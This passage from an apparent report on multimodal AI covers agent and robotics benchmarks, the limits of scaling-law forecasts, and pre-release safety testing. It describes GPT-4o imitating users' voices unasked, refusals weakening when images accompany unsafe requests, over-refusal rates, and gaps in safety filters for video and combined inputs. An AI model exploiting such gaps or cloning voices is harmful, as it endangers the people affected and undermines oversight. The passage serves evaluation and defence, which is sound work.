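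OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the part of OSWorld 2.0 that doesn't need the internet, taking about 40 minutes per task, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Digitalic doesn't state whether OpenAI's figures include partial credit. This matters because an agent that gets nine of the ten steps in a payroll run right would earn most of the partial credit but may still pay everyone the wrong amount.

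People also still outperform AI agents on long tasks that span several systems. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a test published on 27 November that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its developers found significant gaps between agents and people in completing long tasks and in coping with different platforms.

### Robots, glasses and a model that speaks first

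Camera images let a model control physical machines, much as screenshots let it operate software. In RoboDojo, a public test, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using images from the robot's cameras. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, the version it replaced, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots, and that the improvement extended to robotics tasks for which it had never explicitly trained the model.

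Hindustan Times describes Fable 5.2 as best suited to coding and knowledge work. A company that pays for it as a programming assistant also gets a fairly good robot controller. Anthropic knows about this ability, since its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists robotics among the model's advances.

The camera on Google's new glasses already points at whatever the wearer is looking at. Google expects wearers to ask Gemini 4 Live, announced in December 2026, whether the event on a poster fits their calendar, or to have it add an item to a shopping list. Gemini 4 Live also has a feature called proactive video, which doesn't require the wearer to ask.

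When a developer turns on proactive video, the model continuously analyses a live camera or screen feed and speaks only when a change in the scene seems worth mentioning. The feature's first tester is Aira, a service that connects blind and partially sighted people by video call with trained people who describe what the camera shows. Infobae's *Gemini 4 Live está ayudando a usuarios con discapacidad visual a describir* (2026) explains that a model that waits for questions is of limited use here because someone who can't see a room may not know what to ask about it. Aira's prototype follows the feed from the user's phone and points out new things as they come into view, such as a cloth on the floor.

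The hard part is deciding when to speak. Google had trained an earlier accessibility feature on tens of thousands of hours of work by Aira's interpreters, with help from more than 1,000 test users. Aira's engineers then evaluated proactive video on first-person recordings made by blind and partially sighted people. Google reports that the model has the highest published scores among systems of its kind on two public tests of when to speak, OmniInteract and ProactiveVideoQA. A high average score is reassuring, but the model could still fail to warn a blind user at the top of a staircase.

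Aira is still testing the feature with a small group of trusted users, and developers can try it only as a preview. Google hasn't announced whether it will reach the Gemini app or the glasses.

Proactive video also changes what a supplier would have to foresee. When a user asks a question, the question defines the task, and a supplier can at least study the questions people ask. With proactive video, the user gives one general instruction, and what the model does next depends on what passes in front of the camera. In one afternoon, the same instruction could lead the model to comment on a wet floor, a stranger's open handbag or a child who has wandered into the road.

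### What comes in along with the request

People choose what to include when they write, whereas cameras and microphones also record whatever else is nearby. A woman who types "my neighbour shouted at me again" mentions her neighbour without his agreement, but the model receives only those few words about him. If she films the argument, it receives his face, his voice, the number on his door and perhaps his daughter, who happens to be standing behind him. He may object if he notices the filming.

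Faces and voices also identify people, and a person can't replace their voice the way they can replace a leaked password. Afridi and colleagues point out that the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4o listed speaker identification and illicit voice cloning among the risks of the added modalities. Writing style can sometimes identify an author too, but rarely from a sentence or two, whereas a single spoken sentence was enough for the probes of Gemma 4 12B.

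With Gemini 4 Live, Google now lets some developers copy a particular voice if the system has verified the speaker's spoken consent. Google also puts an inaudible watermark in all the speech that the model generates, so that others can detect it later. These measures apply only to the model's output, so they don't protect people whose voices the model receives because they were talking near someone else's phone.

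Continuous capture makes all of this harder to control. A person decides what to include in each photograph, but a video feed left running at Gemini's default frame rate produces 3,600 images an hour that nobody selected. Screenshots create a milder version of this problem. An agent filling in a form may also receive the email open beside it, including anything the sender wrote in confidence.

A text-only model can do many things, but only with material that somebody has already put into words. A multimodal model can also work on rooms, screens and people that nobody has described. Without a camera or screenshots, the care worker can still type, and the computer agent can still use programs that have an interface for other software. Aira's user can't type a description of a room she can't see, so without a camera she would need another person to describe it to her. The camera that makes her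 use possible also captures the other people in the room, so a supplier can't simply remove the risk and keep the benefit.

### Wide but uneven ability

A model that accepts an input may still be bad at many of the tasks that input seems to allow. On 25 November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a robotics benchmark that shows how sharply performance can vary. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes how nine general models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models wrote and ran code to move the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before the scored attempts, which took place in unfamiliar scenes.

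GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, followed by Fable 5.2 with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages in their way, and Astra also mastered a toy piano. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty. Every time a model moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

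In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. Any of them could presumably have written sensible advice on how to carry a fragile dish. Knowledge learned from text carries over to new inputs and outputs, as the boiler example suggests, but perhaps not far enough to be useful.

The format of a problem can matter as much as its content. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 when they typed a small maze out in characters, but generally struggled when they showed it mazes as pictures. A supplier that had tested the model's planning only in text would have overestimated how well it could plan from a photograph of a floor plan.

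Video models are similarly uneven. On VGI-Bench, Veo 3.1 scored 45.9 on arranging and selecting objects but 22.3 on tasks that depend on how a scene changes over time. MiniMax-H3 scored well below Seedance 2.0 overall but did better on puzzles with strict rules, so a deployer who relied on the overall ranking could choose the wrong model for the job.

Voice agents have improved quickly but still need to improve further. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 65.1% on Tau Voice v2, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks in a spoken conversation, and Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6%. Google got the higher score with the model set to reason for longer before answering. Developers can turn that setting down for faster replies, so the quality of help callers get may differ between two companies that use the same model.

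Deployers can also make a model much more capable without changing the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra controlled physical robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes, and the average AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

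## Can a supplier predict what a model will be able to do?

A supplier has to choose a model's size and pay for the computing power to train it before anyone can test the result. It can often forecast the model's average prediction error to within 1% or 2%. Forecasting how well the model will do a particular task is much harder, and the supplier can only try this for tasks it has thought of.

### Scaling laws

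At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for that point is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Developers average the loss over a large body of data that they kept out of the training. A scaling law is a formula that relates this average to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

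L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every word that people write. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Computing power doesn't need its own term because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Developers estimate the five constants from many small training runs, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a larger one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held for text over a more than ten-million-fold range of scale.

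In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) tested whether the formula also works for models that learn from images and text together. They trained 457 models and estimated α at 0.301, which means that a tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term. Their forecasts of the loss of models with 8 billion parameters, larger than any they had fitted the formula to, were off by 0.55% on average. Ten times the computing power reduced the loss by about 11%, almost the same as for GPT-3 on text alone. This rate was similar for models with and without a separate image encoder.

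### When modalities help or hurt each other

A model that learns from two modalities has to share its parameters between them, but it may also learn something from one that helps with the other. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, added both effects to the formula. For two equal datasets, D₁ and D₂, they wrote the loss as:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A′/N^a + B′/(D₁ + D₂)^b

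The first part is the average loss of two separate models. C is the most that the modalities can gain from each other, and the last two terms are the loss that competition between them adds. These terms shrink as the model and the data grow. If C is larger than their sum, the joint model does better than two separate ones.

Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the law to seven pairs of data types, including speech with text and molecules with computer code. For speech and text, they calculated that the benefit of combining the two would outweigh the harm at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and the benefit did outweigh the harm. The forecast is impressive because they had fitted the law to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters, but they tested only one of the seven pairs this way.

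In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured how training on each of text, images and audio affects learning from the other two. Their 268 experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Images interfered strongly with learning from audio. The paper's estimate implies that audio data is worth about 23% less when a third of the training tokens are images. Audio had no clear effect on learning from text or images.

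Sharing a model with other modalities also hurt audio performance the most. If a modality makes up a tenth of the training data, the model performs on it as if it had only a fraction of its parameters: 66% for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio. A supplier that adds a little audio to a model made mostly for text and images could therefore get much weaker audio abilities than the model's size suggests.

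Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law by forecasting nine losses across three new training runs, and eight forecasts were within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss of a finished text model that they trained further on 50 billion tokens, only 10 billion of them text. That loss rose sharply and didn't settle. When 40 billion of the 50 billion tokens were text, the forecasts held. Many suppliers make multimodal models by adding to a finished language model, so this exception matters in practice. Khandelwal and colleagues also warn that the law's constants depend on choices such as how the model turns images and sound into tokens, so another developer would have to estimate its own.

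### Why the loss doesn't show which tasks will work

An average loss can combine opposite effects. In Khandelwal and colleagues' main estimate, text interfered with learning from images. When they separated two kinds of image task, they found that text helped the model describe images but made it worse at generating them.

A new ability may also change the average loss too little to be noticed. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on reading a number off a display, such as the boiler's, and that when the model learns to do this, the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to almost nothing. The average loss falls by only 0.005. With an average loss of about 2, Shukor and colleagues' forecasting error of 0.55% comes to 0.011, about twice as much. A supplier could forecast the loss this accurately and still not foresee that the model would be able to read displays.

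Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the average loss fell smoothly during training while learning in one modality stalled. In one run, the loss on speech tokens stayed flat for about 15,000 training steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they do tasks.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argues that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its ability at a specific task, much as a season's average weather is easier to forecast than a single day's. Its clearest example is GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got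 80%. On a broad knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, DeepMind's language model Gopher scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters but 60% at 280 billion. Someone who had tested only the smaller models of the time would have had little reason to expect either result, though today's leading models do both tasks easily.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that this combination pushes companies to release models before they understand them. Because the loss is predictable and lower loss tends to go with better performance on average, a company can estimate roughly how well a very large model will perform, which makes training it a safer investment. But the company can't predict which specific abilities the model will have, and some may be harmful. It may not know even after training, because users can type in anything, and an ability may stay hidden until someone happens to enter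 the right input.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected dozens of examples in which models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved quickly. Under this definition, nobody can forecast an emergent ability by extending the performance curve of smaller models.

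One of their examples shows that experts can misread a failure. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

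In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a payroll run has ten steps, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The whole run then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of failed steps | Chance that the whole run succeeds |
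|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If larger models improve steadily at single steps, the average number of failed steps falls steadily too. But if a researcher counts only perfect runs, the score climbs from 11% to 90%, and a model that gets 60% of the steps right would have fewer than one perfect run in a hundred. On a small test, that model would probably score zero and seem to lack the ability.

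Multiple-choice tests can produce a similar effect. A model gets a point only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than every other option. With four options, it could raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 24% without gaining a point.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and the jumps became smooth curves. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, one for multiple choice and one that required an exact match with the right answer.

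They also produced artificial jumps in image tasks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained networks of different sizes to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly with size, but when they gave credit only if every character in a set was classified correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had seen the loss improve in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but they pointed out that this didn't explain why the scores jumped or let anyone predict the model size at which they would. They also noted that many emergent abilities appeared in classification tasks, where errors can't build up over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered part of this objection. When they rescored multiple-choice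 tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, using the probability given to the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

This reply shows that a sudden rise in a score isn't enough to prove that the model changed suddenly. It also gives suppliers a practical way to get earlier warning, by measuring single steps and probabilities as well as finished tasks. It doesn't show that every jump is an artefact. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that models may still have emergent abilities, and they couldn't test several of the models because these were private.

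It also leaves much of the supplier's problem unsolved. For a deployer that needs the whole payroll run to succeed, the change from 11% to 90% matters, whatever the curve for single steps looks like. Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored existing models' results on existing tests. To forecast the same change, a supplier would need to know that payroll mattered, divide it into steps and test smaller models on those steps.

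### How good are forecasts of test scores?

Researchers have tried to forecast a model's task performance by predicting its loss and then relating that loss to a test score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

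Small changes in the set-up could also change the result. On a test of common-sense questions, scores for one research group's models improved smoothly, while scores for another group's models rose and fell. The groups had trained on some of the same data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that each developer has to check whether a trend holds in its own setting, though they think better methods may solve some of these problems.

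*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one such method, a neural network trained on the records of many open models. The network forecasts a model's later test scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming that every task follows the same type of curve. Its average error over 66 language tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

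A forecast with a small average error is accurate enough for many purposes, but small errors add up over long tasks. If a supplier forecasts that a model will get 97% of payroll steps right and it actually gets 99%, the supplier will expect 74% of ten-step runs to succeed when the true figure is 90%. A small average error can also include a few large misses, which may be the cases that matter most for safety.

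The accuracy of any forecast is also limited because a model's test score varies slightly between the last stages of training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined this variation in a 13-billion-parameter language model on 30 tasks. Some single tasks were easier to forecast than averages over many tasks. Trivia questions with short answers were among the easiest.

Most of this work is about text, but *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) proposes a formula for predicting how well a model will handle images and text together. The formula uses the amount of multimodal training data and a score for the underlying language model's general ability, based on public tests. This could be useful to a supplier that adds image input to a finished language model, because the supplier can calculate that score before starting.

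However, larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on image tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images. It found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on a particular type of question. With so many comparisons, some of these reversals could be due to chance, but several gaps were larger than 20 percentage points. Visual perception and spatial reasoning across several images were among the worst affected areas, and questions about diagrams were less affected. A supplier that tested a small model on spatial questions and assumed the large one would do at least as well could be wrong by a wide margin.

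For audio, Khandelwal and colleagues' law predicts a model's loss but not whether the model can follow a phone call or recognise a speaker. They left long videos to future work.

### Knowing which tests to write

All of these methods require an existing test. The neural forecaster needs the model's earlier scores on that test, and Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to measure smaller steps applies only once a supplier has chosen a task. A supplier could correctly forecast the model's score on every test it uses and still miss an important ability that none of those tests measures.

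Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether real defendants arrested in Florida would reoffend, based on short descriptions of them. They chose this example because it was so objectionable, and they don't think anyone should use a language model for this. Nobody had built the models for the task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial program made for the purpose. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

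The models' accuracy increased with their size, so a supplier could probably have forecast it from the smaller models. But the supplier would have had no reason to run the test unless someone had first thought of the behaviour as a possibility. The same is true of Veo 3's maze-solving and of GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated a user's voice without being asked.

More input types make it harder to compile such a list, because a test written for text may need separate versions for photographs, speech and video, and some tasks exist in only one of these forms. Forecasts of test scores cover only what the model can do, not how or where people will use it.

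### Abilities that appear after release

Even a complete list of tests would cover only the ways of using the model that the supplier tried, and people keep finding better ones after release. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2022 researchers reported that large language models solved many more reasoning problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues list a version for GPT-3 that needs only an instruction, not worked examples. The method doesn't change the model, so anyone with access to a suitable model could use it as soon as they read about it.

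Tests on small models would have given a supplier little warning of what larger ones could do. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions worsened performance in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it in those with around 100 billion, although other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. A supplier that tried either method on a small model might reasonably have concluded that the method was useless.

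Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of a task, can greatly reduce the size a model needs to do that task. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning LaMDA models to write down intermediate results began to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters, over 4,000 times fewer. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but it suggests that the size at which an ability appears depends heavily on the method. It is often unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one, but this makes little difference to a supplier that lets customers fine-tune its models.

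Fine-tuning a model for one purpose doesn't necessarily remove its other capabilities. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Ganguli and colleagues report that, with the right inputs, players could still get it to discuss any topic, so the game in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. Scaling laws for the loss describe only the initial training, so they cover a shrinking share of what determines a model's abilities.

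Forecasters can include some of these later factors. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a test score from both the computing power used in training and the amount of material in the prompt. The paper reports that this worked for two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses results from many models to estimate the highest score that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of computing power once they have refined the model. This ceiling is more useful than an average to a supplier worried about a dangerous ability, but it reflects only the refinements that people have tried so far.

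Tools are harder to include in a prediction because the ability depends on both the model and the tool. OpenAI could not have measured how reliably GPT-6 Astra would stand up bottles with Robocurve's improved controls before Robocurve built them.

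## How much can testing before release cover?

A supplier can test for any failure it has thought of, and outside testers can find some that it hasn't. But a model that passes thousands of tests in a row could still fail thousands of times over millions of uses, and even that estimate assumes the tests resemble real use. Tests of speech, images and video often don't, because suppliers and researchers create many of them artificially.

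### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

GPT-4o is an old model now, but it shows what happens when a supplier adds a new kind of input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how more than 100 outside testers red teamed the model, searching it for harmful behaviour and weaknesses, between early March and late June 2024. The testers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had backgrounds in fields such as medicine, law, linguistics and child safety. OpenAI gave them access to more modalities as the work went on.

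| Phase | Testers | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | text, audio | text, audio | single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | text, audio, images | text, audio | single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | text, audio, images | text, audio, images | multiple exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | audio, video | audio | real-time conversation in the iPhone app |

The testers worked through an internal tool until the last phase, when they used the model as a customer would. They also started testing video only in that phase, so they spent much less time on it than on speech.

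During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. The company already knew that people might use a voice generator to impersonate others, but this imitation was accidental. In response, OpenAI trained the model on examples spoken in a few preset voices, which it had created with actors, and added a separate classifier that stops the model mid-speech if its voice isn't one of these. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About one in 25 of its alarms in English was false.

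Stopping GPT-4o from identifying speakers was harder. OpenAI trained it to refuse when a user asks who a voice belongs to, but to still name the source of a famous quotation. If a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, for example, the model should answer "Abraham Lincoln". The released model still failed to refuse 2% of the requests it should have refused, down from 17% in an early version, and mishandled 17% of the harmless ones, down from 30%.

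OpenAI also tested what GPT-4o would infer about a speaker. It wanted the model to refuse to guess traits a voice can't show, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about those it might show, such as an accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%.

The voice classifier did better than the training partly because its task was clearly defined. OpenAI had a short list of permitted voices, and any other voice was an error, but nobody can write a similar list of permitted inferences about a person.

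Most of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks used only text and images, not audio, the new modality. The persuasion tests did include audio. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk of persuasion as low for voice and barely medium for text. It had feared that speech might be more persuasive than writing, and it could not have known without a separate study that voice would get the lower rating.

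### Tests made by turning text into speech

OpenAI already had many safety tests in text, so it reused them to test GPT-4o on speech. A speech generator read each test aloud, GPT-4o received the recording, and OpenAI scored the words of the reply. This let OpenAI run far more spoken tests than it otherwise could have, but it listed several limits of the method.

Some text, such as equations and computer code, doesn't work well aloud. When the model gets a spoken question wrong, the error may come from the speech generator that read it. OpenAI left out or rewrote tests containing such text, reasoning that people were unlikely to speak it to the model. Scoring only the words also misses problems with the sound of the reply, including an unexpected voice, though the voice classifier covers some of these.

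Generated speech may not resemble what people say to the model, and this is the limit that matters most for foreseeing use. Real users mumble, get upset, and talk while a television is on or someone else is speaking. OpenAI tested part of this gap by generating the test speech in voices based on 27 English speakers from a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did about as well with these voices as with OpenAI's own, and its safety behaviour didn't vary, but all the recordings were still generated. OpenAI's testers also reported, without figures, that the model's safety behaviour sometimes weakened with poor sound, noise, echoes or interruptions.

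OpenAI's 2026 guide to evaluating voice agents advises developers to test in three stages, and uses a restaurant's booking line as its example. A caller asks for a table on 7 August, then corrects the date to 6 August. The first stage uses a generated recording to test whether the agent can follow the correction. The second uses a recording of a real person on a bad line to test whether the agent can still do so when the correction is hard to hear. OpenAI strongly prefers human recordings for this stage because they are the best evidence of how real voices, microphones and rooms affect the agent. In the third stage, a second AI model plays the caller in a whole conversation, to test what happens when the caller interrupts or changes her mind later. The guide also tells developers to check that the booking exists, since an agent can confirm a booking it never made.

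A restaurant can do all of this because it knows what its callers want. OpenAI would have to do it for every business that might use the model for phone calls.

### GPT-Live and recordings from real use

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live, a pair of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. By then the company had recordings of people talking to its earlier voice models, which it did not have in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results on two sets of tests.

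For the first set, OpenAI took recordings that users had agreed to share, removed personal details, and chose cases that its earlier models had not handled ideally. For the second, it wrote prompts based on its safety policies, including prompts about rare and borderline situations, and turned them into speech. The table compares the larger GPT-Live model with the one it replaced. A score of 1 is perfect.

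| Category | Real prompts, old model | Real prompts, GPT-Live | Synthetic prompts, old model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

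OpenAI picked hard cases for both sets, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in real use. A score of 0.97 doesn't mean that 3% of conversations go wrong. Choosing cases that the old models had handled badly also tends to exaggerate the new model's improvement.

On emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the model for companionship, GPT-Live did much better than the old model on the synthetic prompts. It did slightly worse on the real ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. If OpenAI had used only the synthetic prompts, it would have seen a clear improvement that the real prompts don't confirm.

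OpenAI calls the two sets complementary for this reason. Synthetic prompts can cover dangers that are clear but too rare to turn up in a sample of recordings. Real conversations are more ambiguous and often longer, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. According to OpenAI, failures in these conversations can be subtler and less severe, but they still matter. Emotional reliance probably develops over many exchanges, so it would be especially hard to reproduce in a synthetic prompt.

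Both sets may still leave out real voices in real rooms. OpenAI describes transcribing the real recordings before generating the model's responses. If GPT-Live received only the transcripts, that set tested real words without their sound, and the audio in the other set was computer-generated. OpenAI's red teamers did try various disturbances of the audio, but the company gives no scores for these.

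The red teamers started early, with a version of the model that had no safety training, to find out where it needed the most work. By default, it complied with OpenAI's policy on impersonation and voice cloning, which had needed special safeguards in 2024. It did not do so for sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, so OpenAI concentrated on those. A supplier that reused its priorities from the last model would have focused on the wrong risks.

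Recordings of real use have to come from an earlier product. OpenAI could collect them for voice because people had been using its voice mode for nearly two years. A supplier releasing the first model that processes a live camera feed and speaks without being prompted has no such recordings unless it first tries the model with a small group of users.

### Does safety training on text carry over?

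Developers mostly use text examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, because unsafe images, recordings and videos are much harder to collect. If this training carried over fully to other types of input, a supplier could test refusals in text alone and assume that they hold for the other types.

Safe behavior in text seems to carry over well to speech. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same safety tests as text and as generated speech, the model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the spoken ones. It also avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. But the spoken tests were clean recordings of the same words, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a request shouted in a noisy street.

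Images are a bigger problem. *MMAligner* (2026) compared how often six models refused unsafe requests in text alone and in versions with the same meaning that included an image. In the four open models, the refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points when an image was included. Two of these, from the older LLaVA family, refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images. Refusal rates fell less in the two closed models, from 83% to 57% and from 69% to 47%. The paper attributes the drop to the models' safety training, not to the image making the harmful purpose harder to recognise.

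An update can also weaken safety more for one type of input than for another. In 2025, Google's internal tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 4.1% more unsafe text than the model before it, but 9.6% more unsafe captions for images, according to OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025). If Google had repeated only the text tests, it would have underestimated the decline in safety.

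*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) suggests why training on text only partly works. The researchers used text alone to find a model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal vectors that separates requests it refuses from those it answers. They then strengthened this pattern while the model processed images and videos. Under certain conditions, the model refused more unsafe requests without further training. In one video test, the gain for the open model Qwen3-VL was 59.4%. The tendency to refuse therefore seems to be partly shared between modalities, but images and videos don't trigger it as reliably as text does.

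This means a supplier may not need thousands of unsafe videos to repair a weakness. The supplier still has to test each input type, because text results alone would not have revealed the weakness.

### Recognising unsafe requests

Many suppliers also use a filter, a second model that checks requests before the main model answers them. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven general multimodal models and eight dedicated filters could label requests as safe or unsafe. It combined 37 existing collections into a set of 183,977 samples. About a fifth were harmless, and the rest were sorted into ten kinds of harm. The test did not measure whether models refuse unsafe requests, and a model may recognise an unsafe request and still answer it.

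The systems caught an average of 86% of unsafe requests in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video. When text and sound came with the video, they caught 93%. This comparison covered nine of the 15 possible combinations of the four input types. For example, it left out images with sound but no text, which is what a model receives when a user sends a photograph and asks a question aloud.

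The systems also did badly when harmless text and a harmless image were unsafe together. A question about giving a baby two spoonfuls is harmless by itself, and so is a photograph of a bottle of medicine for adults, but a model that answers "yes" to the two together could cause serious harm. In a collection of such pairs, the systems caught an average of 39%. A supplier that tests text and images separately will not find this weakness, however many tests it runs.

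A high detection rate can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model, caught every unsafe video, so it would have ranked first in a test made up only of unsafe videos. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the videos with blank ones, it labelled half of them unsafe, and it labelled nearly all blank images unsafe too. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes on blank inputs, but it flagged as unsafe 37% of harmless picture questions whose wording resembled known attacks.

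A video filter's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. On video, its larger version scored 81.2 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 45.4 for a general model. Wang and colleagues tested the same filter and found it almost perfect on two video collections that had contributed to its training. It caught only 8% of the unsafe videos in a collection that had not, a weakness that a deployer could not have seen from the first two results.

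Filters can also receive incomplete information. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4o checked a transcript of the conversation, so it couldn't detect tone or background sound. Zhu and colleagues point out that a filter has a similar problem if it treats a video as separate pictures when each picture is harmless and only their order shows what is going on.

### Recognising a dangerous situation

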